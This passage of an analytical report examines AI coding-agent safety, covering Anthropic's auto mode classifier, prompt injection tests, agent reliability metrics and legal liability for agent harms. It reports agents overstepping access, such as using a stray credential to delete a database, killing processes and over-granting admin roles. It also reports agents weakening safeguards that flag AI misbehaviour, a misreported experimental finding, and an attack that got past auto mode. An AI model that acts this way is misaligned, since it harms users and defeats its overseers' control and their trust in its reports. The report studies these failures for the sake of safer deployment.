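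Users also chose their mode at that time. People working on delicate systems may have kept the prompts on, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length biases the comparison in the other direction. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, auto mode's record is better per action than per session. Anthropic also doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

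The productivity figure has the same self-selection problem. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests. Programmers who hand a lot of work to agents gain the most from turning prompts off, and they probably submitted more code to begin with. A fair test would assign the mode at random, or at least compare the same people before and after they switched. More submissions also mean more code for colleagues to review.

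Some gain is still very plausible, because auto mode allows work that prompts would make impossible. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. With prompts on, the agent would have stopped at the first command that needed his approval.

Auto mode blocked some high-stakes actions inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of computing in a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training runs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. Noyan's classifier was meant to prevent this kind of over-granting, but here the agent itself was about to grant the excess permission.

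### Commissioned attacks and the Codex comparison

Anthropic paid two outside groups to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks it had withheld. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

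Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which uses automated review differently. Codex works inside a sandbox by default, and its reviewer, Auto-review, considers only requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user after the other three. In OpenAI's own tests on invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overstepping actions.

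For the comparison, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times:

| Agent | Checks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| The same Claude models | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None | 19.03% |

With no checks at all, about 2 in every 2,160 attacks on the Claude models succeeded (second row), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. This weakens the first row as evidence for auto mode, which is how Anthropic presents it. The difference between the products in this test comes mostly from the models. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded from 137 to 42 in 720, a reduction of over two-thirds.

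There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the result. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. This could have made them more effective against the newer Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since trained against the older model's weaknesses. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. Finally, running one scenario ten times is much less informative than running ten different scenarios. If each scenario either works on every run or fails on every run, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios working.

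### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent should touch or how much damage it could risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

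Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Version control can restore such a file, but it can't necessarily undo what other programs have done after reading it.

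Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their requests were a different kind of work from Anthropic's sample. They chose requests in which consent was unclear, so the result fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier struggles to judge consent. A deployer whose staff write vague requests should probably expect a miss rate between 17% and 70.3%.

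*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) looked at harm that doesn't appear in the text of a command. A programmer might ask an agent to clear out old build files by running `make clean`. A file in the project determines what that command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

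In a test of auto mode on 682 tasks where carrying out an ordinary request carelessly would do damage, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. On another 102 tasks, in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. The auto mode runs used the real Claude Code program but with other companies' models as the agent and classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells. The runs with no approval step used a different program to operate the agent, which may account for some of the difference.

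Wu and colleagues propose a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with the network off. It records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and a model uses this record to decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same models, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2% of the matching harmless commands. Seeing the effects mattered more than strictness. In a separate comparison, a reviewer that saw the whole conversation but not the commands' effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

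Caper's designers ran this evaluation, and no attacker in it tried to detect the trial run and behave well until it was over. The method also works only for effects inside the copy. At PocketOS the destructive action was a request to Railway's server, so a trial run with the network off would have shown the attempted connection, but not that it would delete the database.

Deliberate attackers can get past auto mode as well. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that succeeded about 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. After a mistaken block, the agent usually has to retry once, but here the block left the attacker's program running. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, with restricted network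 access and no credentials within reach.

### The wider rollout and the advice to check by hand

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, including sessions run through other companies' cloud services. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for US medical privacy law.

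On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published results all come from Claude Code, where users can reverse many mistakes through version control, but version control can't undo an email that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if someone who checks three important changes a day, on a system they will have to repair, is much more attentive than a paid tester clicking through dozens of prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests this may be true, but nobody has published a test.

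Some customers already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Gusto also routes its agents' connections through a system that gives them narrow permissions before auto mode checks any action. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

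Anthropic doesn't rely on the classifier alone either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises the company's case for fixed limits on files, networks and the surrounding software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company writes that better safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage "only grows" as agents gain capabilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If automated checks cut destructive actions to a ninth, and a company responds by granting access that makes each one ten times as damaging, the expected damage rises by about 11%.

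## Measuring whether agents are becoming more reliable: the Princeton study

Auto mode adds a check outside the agent without changing the agent's own behaviour. A developer can also try to build an agent that attempts fewer destructive actions, which lowers p in the opening section's formula.

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this number leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. Two agents might each complete 80% of their file-management tasks, but one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them. The researchers, all at Princeton University, studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railway signals. They found four properties that recur across these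 fields and worked out how to measure each in agents.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs under the same conditions. An inconsistent airline agent might approve a refund on three attempts and refuse the same request on two others. The study also measures whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

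Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter. A web service may time out, a database may start returning dates in a different format, or a customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The score is the agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1.

Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. The study also measures discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.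 The agent that always claims 70% would score 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that claimed 95% when it succeeded and 30% when it failed would score 0.97.

Safety here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule of its task, such as a requirement to check a caller's identity, and how much harm follows. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

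The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that does the worst possible harm on 1 task in 100 still has a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted as a quarter of the overall score, that harm would lower the total by only 0.0025. The researchers instead recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard limit on deployment.

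The safety score has the same weakness in a milder form. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4 tasks in 100 also scores 0.99, although almost any deployer would prefer it to the first agent. A deployer deciding on access should probably ignore the score and look at the number of severe violations.

### Why 90% success is less than it sounds

For each task, the study calculates the consistency of the agent's results as

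**(2p − 1)²**

and then averages over all tasks. In this formula p is the share of runs that succeed on one task, not the chance of a destructive attempt as before. Five successes in five runs score 1, four in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

Five failures in five runs also score 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. If one always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1, and a deployer can learn which tasks it completes and assign it only those. If the other succeeds in three of five runs on every task, it scores 0.04, and the deployer has to check everything it does.

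However, five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2 rather than 0, because it would sometimes succeed or fail several times in a row by luck.

Another way to measure consistency is to count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight independent attempts. Researchers often report instead whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same agent would look almost perfect on that measure. That is a reasonable standard for a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the best result, but a company whose agent handles eight refunds needs all eight to be right.

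The 43% figure applies if every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the others would pass all eight attempts on 90% of tasks. Current models seem to fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a November study of 18 language models, used 136 groups of four similar prompts. The best models solved nearly everything at least once, but the gaps between models widened when a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each. Even a model with a 99% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 independent answers all right only 85% of the time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

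### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the other 26.

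The agents ran each task five times. The researchers set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses words) to zero where the model allowed it. The results still varied because servers process requests in batches of changing size, which changes how the arithmetic rounds. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and the agent may then take a different action.

To test robustness, the researchers used five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats in the tools' data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished. Another language model checked the records for broken rules.

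Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though the models became substantially more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency of results remained low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

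Other properties improved more. Recent models were much better calibrated, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

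The drop in violations is the most relevant result for a deployer worried about deleted databases, since it is the closest the study comes to measuring p. More consistency would make tests more informative, because a harmless trial is strong evidence of what will happen in production if the agent does the same thing on every run. It would not lower p by itself, since an agent can delete the wrong database every time.

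The robustness score could even reward an agent for exceeding its permissions. The researchers introduced several kinds of failure, including authentication errors. If an agent responds to one by searching the disk for another credential and then finishes the task, its success rate does not drop, so it looks robust. This is close to what the PocketOS agent did. Only the safety score could count against it, and only if someone had written a rule against using other credentials.

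The agents gave their confidence ratings at the end, so the ratings can help a deployer choose which results to check, but they come too late to prevent a deletion.

### Reasons to doubt the headline

The study used two benchmarks, which cover few of the jobs companies give to agents. The researchers ran each benchmark with one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and a product such as Claude Code might have given different results. They also set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Using a language model to find violations adds errors too.

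Mistakes in a benchmark can also make agents look unreliable. Agents appeared less predictable and less safe on the full set of τ-bench tasks than on the 26 sound tasks, because a wrong answer key made correct, confident answers count as overconfident failures. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, which was then corrected.

The study excludes deliberate attacks, so it does not cover prompt injection. A deployer whose agent reads email from strangers could therefore see a good reliability score and still be at high risk.

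The headline result also depends on how the researchers combined their measures. Getting the same result each time counts for only a ninth of the overall score, the same as using a similar amount of time and money. A deployer may not care if an agent reads two files in a different order, though such variation can be a useful warning. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs by six models on 19 tasks. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where their choice and order of tools varied little, and 61.2% of the time where they varied more. Easy tasks probably produce both steady behaviour and correct answers, so making an agent follow a fixed order might not make it more accurate. A deployer can still use the variation to find tasks that need closer checking, without knowing the right answers.

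### Would enough capability be sufficient?

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail, so greater capability does not guarantee reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that it would at 100% accuracy, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But they say current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

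The point about harder benchmarks matters less to a company deploying an agent, because the company's own tasks do not become harder when researchers write a new test. An agent could approach perfect accuracy at processing invoices while failing at other tasks.

One result supports the optimists. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026) tested how well agents find the root causes of computer failures, running a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. The share solved on some runs but not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the share solved on all three runs rose by at least 26 points. Sol's advantage was mostly consistency, roughly the opposite of the Princeton finding. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of diagnosis, but it shows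 that a more capable model can sometimes be much more consistent.

Even so, high accuracy alone would not justify broad access. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of tasks fails about 82 times in 82,500. In the opening section's invented example, broad access is worthwhile only if fewer than one of those failures is destructive. Accuracy does not measure how many failures are destructive, because it counts a badly formatted report and a deleted database as one failure each.

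### Delegated work in late 2026

Stronger models have appeared since the Princeton tests, and evidence about them comes mainly from attempts to hand over real work. The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, against the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, since a manager would reject or revise the work.

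In one case GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. No permission setting would have caught this mistake, because the agent was allowed to run the experiment and write the report.

The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A deployer therefore can't assume that a top-ranked model's work is ready to use without checking.

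Progress on some jobs has been quick. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The best agent initially matched or beat a paid professional's work on 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

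OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) show a steep rise:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may explain only part of this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. When people stop giving an agent the jobs it fails, the company gets more useful work from it, but the agent does not become more dependable. Researchers also complained to OpenAI about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

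The success rate varied widely by job. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring presumably needs little more than read access, while code for running models eventually changes a live system. If that pattern is common, agents may be most dependable on the jobs that need the least access, and a deployer could hand over a lot of work without granting much access.

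None of these figures estimates p, because Epoch, the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI all measured whether the work was good enough, not how often an agent damaged something while doing it.

### Training agents to stop

When an agent meets a restriction, it can report the problem and stop, or look for a way around it. Its training affects which it does. If a developer rewards only completed tasks, the agent gets no more reward for stopping than for failing, but it gets the full reward for a successful workaround.

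Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, released in September 2026, takes the opposite priority and puts human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so no results exist.

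Current models evidently do not follow such a rule dependably. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported the same month that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

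OpenAI says it has made progress. It tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour, without the extra protections its products normally add. OpenAI reports that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model in the test. This is encouraging, but a ranking on such tasks does not show how often the model would cause damage in ordinary work.

Many failures are temporary, so a developer can't just train an agent to stop whenever something fails. If a search service is down, a good research assistant tries again, uses a different search engine and mentions the missing source in its report. If a server refuses a request for lack of permission, the assistant should not look for a stronger credential. An agent can work around an obstacle as long as it stays within the access it received for the task. It can't always tell from an error message whether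 a workaround would exceed that access, because an expired token and a deliberate refusal can look much the same.

Stopping also leaves work unfinished. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to report errors and stop, and it completed only about a fifth of the scenarios. Suppose each stop costs $30 in staff time. If an agent has broad access and a destructive workaround could cause a $500,000 loss, stopping is cheaper when more than about 1 workaround in 16,700 would be destructive. With narrow access and a possible loss of $5,000, the threshold is about 1 in 167.

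Narrow permissions therefore seem to make an agent's willingness to stop less important, but only if its workarounds stay within those permissions. At PocketOS the workaround did not, so the possible loss was as great as if the agent had been given broad access. An agent trained to stop would not use a stronger credential, so the training makes restrictions more effective, and a deployer has reason to want both the training and narrow permissions.

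### How much testing would justify broad access?

Showing with 95% confidence that destructive errors are rarer than 1 in 82,500 would take roughly 250,000 error-free tasks, as estimated in the opening section. If the true error rate is r, the chance of completing n independent tasks without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so ruling out a rate of 1 in N or higher takes about 3 × N error-free tasks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For N = 82,500, it gives 247,500 tasks.

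An error during the test raises the number needed:

| Rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,500 | 22,500 | about 35,600 | about 47,200 |
| 1 in 82,500 | 247,500 | about 391,000 | about 519,000 |
| 1 in 825,000 | 2,475,000 | about 3.9 million | about 5.2 million |

The first row matches the earlier case in which good backups reduced the possible loss, and the last matches the case in which better-fitted permissions blocked only 2% of tasks. As narrow permissions block fewer tasks, a deployer needs much stronger evidence to justify giving them up.

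The Princeton study was not designed to provide this much evidence. It ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if all 130 were independent and free of violations, they would rule out only violation rates above about 1 in 43.

Someone also has to check whether each test task caused damage. If the checker misses one destructive error in five, the number of tasks required rises from 247,500 to about 309,000. The checker must also be able to tell what counts as damage. Rabanser and colleagues note that engineers normally define failure, the expected mix of tasks and the operating conditions before they calculate a failure rate. For agents, all three remain vague. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and two reasonable people could disagree on whether it failed.

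Real tasks are not independent either. Suppose a company's 247,500 tasks are ten routine jobs repeated 24,750 times each. If the danger lies in how a job is set up, such as a script that points to the wrong database, the repetitions add almost no information. The company effectively has ten observations, and ten jobs without an accident are compatible with a danger in as many as 26% of similar jobs. Most companies will be between these extremes, since agents fail partly because of the task and partly by chance.

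Tasks also depend on shared services. When one goes down, every agent can start looking for workarounds on the same afternoon, after months in which none had reason to. Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. One who finds a planted instruction that works will use it again, so a year without attacks is of little use in predicting what will happen when the first one comes.

When the developer releases a new model, it may fail in ways the old one did not, because the 247,500 tasks were evidence about one model with a particular set of tools and instructions. Earlier test results can easily miss faults like GPT-5.6's deletion of users' personal folders. Those results are still useful if the new model behaves much like the old one, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies and the count has to restart. Epoch's October and November rounds, about a month apart, used different versions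 of both leading models. Finishing all 247,500 tasks within 30 days would take 8,250 tasks a day.

Aviation has a far stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers do not rely on test flights. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically under operating conditions its makers have specified. Developers cannot yet meet either requirement for an agent that may open any web page and do something different on each run.

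A developer could reach 247,500 tasks quickly by combining the records of many customers, but the average can mislead individual customers. Suppose a thousand companies run equal numbers of tasks. At ten of them, an unusual set-up leads the agent to make a destructive error once in 825 tasks, and at the other 990 it never makes one. The average is 1 in 82,500, which understates the error rate at those ten companies by a factor of 100.

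Testing the dangerous situations directly takes fewer runs. Suppose that destructive errors happen only when an agent meets a failed login or an ambiguous request to delete something, and that these situations arise in 1 task in 100. The deployer then needs to show an error rate below 1 in 825 in those situations, which takes 2,475 independent tests. But someone has to list the situations beforehand and know how common they are. Few people would have thought to include a domain-management token that could also delete a database and its backups.

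A deployer can also reduce the proof it needs by reducing the possible loss. With good backups, as in the opening example, the test takes about seven and a half months at 100 tasks a day instead of almost seven years. That might just fit between two model updates if the deployer can keep using the older version.

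## When the deployer pays: Air Canada's chatbot and California's autonomy rule

An agent will probably cause harm eventually, however long its deployer tests it. Whoever is harmed bears the cost unless a court or a settlement shifts it to someone else. Courts usually shift it by finding negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Some laws instead impose strict liability, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. An injured customer often thinks first of suing the deployer, because that is the company they dealt with.

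### Wrong advice on a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

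Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then filed a claim for $880 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it made a false or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

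Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website. (A BBC article that California's legislators later quoted attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but they are Rivers's summary of its argument.)

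He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. (They should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers worked from written submissions, and neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was using or supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

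Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but he had little evidence of what care it had taken. He relied mostly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the linked page, which Air Canada could not explain. A court that followed him closely would hold deployers almost strictly liable for what their software tells customers, because it would treat a wrong answer as careless unless the deployer proved otherwise. Another court might ask how often the chatbot was wrong and how much it would have cost to catch the error.

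The ruling applies only partly to agents that take actions. If a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers as it is for a static page, it would be strange to excuse the company when its agent cancels the wrong booking. But negligent misrepresentation requires a statement and a person who relied on it, and a deletion involves neither. PocketOS's customers would have had to sue for breach of contract or ordinary negligence, and a court would have had to decide how a careful deployer handles stray tokens and backups. The drivers who came to collect their cars had no contract with PocketOS, so it isn't clear that PocketOS owed them a duty of care.

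*Moffatt* also does not address how a deployer and a developer should share a loss, since Air Canada was the only defendant and the decision does not mention who built the chatbot.

### Employees, contractors and software

Air Canada's argument used terms from agency law, in which an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The argument would have been odd even for a human agent, because companies are generally liable for what their representatives tell customers in the course of the job, and employers generally have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone while working.

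If the law treated AI agents as employees, a company could not escape liability by replacing its workers with AI, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee did something legally wrong. In a Pennsylvania case the paper cites, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the whole award.

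An AI agent can't have a share of fault like that employee's 19%. Negligence is the breach of a duty, and software owes no duties to the stranger whose files it deletes or to the company that runs it, so strictly speaking there is no fault to pass on to the employer. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. That test would work for many mistakes but is less useful for one that no person would make, such as deleting 48,000 files through links that a script failed to recognise.

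An AI agent also has no assets, so liability can only influence the people and companies around it. Human employees, by contrast, have their own reason to be careful, because an injured person can sue a careless employee as well as the employer.

Applying the usual test for who counts as an employee to AI agents causes a different problem, because the more careful company could face more liability. Companies are normally liable for the carelessness of their employees but not of independent contractors, and the main difference is how much control the company has over the way the work is done. Suppose one deployer limits its agent's tools and approves the important steps, while another gives its agent an administrator's password and checks the results at the end of the week. The first looks more like an employer and the second more like a contractor's client.

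This risk is easy to overstate. Courts often look at whether a company had the right to control the work, even if it didn't use that right, and almost any deployer can narrow its agent's credentials or switch the agent off. A company can also be negligent itself, for instance by giving a contractor keys that the job did not require. Such claims seem to suit AI agents better than employment law does, because they depend on how the deployer handled access, testing and backups.

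### The defence that California removed

California's legislature has addressed a narrower problem, defendants who blame the AI. AB 316 passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law has been in force since January 2026 and adds one short section to the state's Civil Code.

*California AB 316* (2025), available in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines AI broadly enough to cover chatbots, agents and probably spam filters. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, including the company that trained a model, a company that adapted it and the deployer that used it. None of them may argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

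Defendants can still raise every other defence. They can present evidence about causation, for example that the files were corrupt before the agent ran. They can also argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or that another person or company was at fault.

The legislature spelled out these remaining defences late in the process. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. The Senate added the clarification on 2 September 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*, 2025).

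AB 316 probably won't change many outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence and cited *Moffatt* as a failed attempt. It added that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The state's Appropriations Committee, however, warned that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits.

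### A $100,000 loss under AB 316

Suppose an accounting firm in California runs an agent that another company developed, and the agent deletes a client's records. The client loses $100,000 and sues both companies for negligence. Neither company can defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

The firm can still argue that the developer sold a model that often confuses folders, and the developer can argue that the firm gave the agent deletion rights it did not need. Both can argue that the client should have kept copies.

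A jury might put 60% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the developer and 10% on the client. If each company pays only for its own share, the firm owes $60,000 and the developer $30,000. Another jury might reverse the two companies' shares. AB 316 allows either verdict because it has no rule for dividing a loss. A contract between the companies could also change who finally pays. If the jury finds that both companies took reasonable care, the client bears the whole $100,000 unless another law applies, such as the product liability rules in the next section.

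AB 316 would also allow a defence like Amazon's "user error" explanation of its Kiro outage, because Amazon blamed a person for setting the permissions too broadly.

### Can a deployer foresee an unpredictable agent?

A deployer that can't argue "the agent did it" may argue instead that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do that. In practice, the two arguments could be hard to tell apart.

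Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the defence that an agent's action was unforeseeable should usually fail. Negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible actions by agents a known kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

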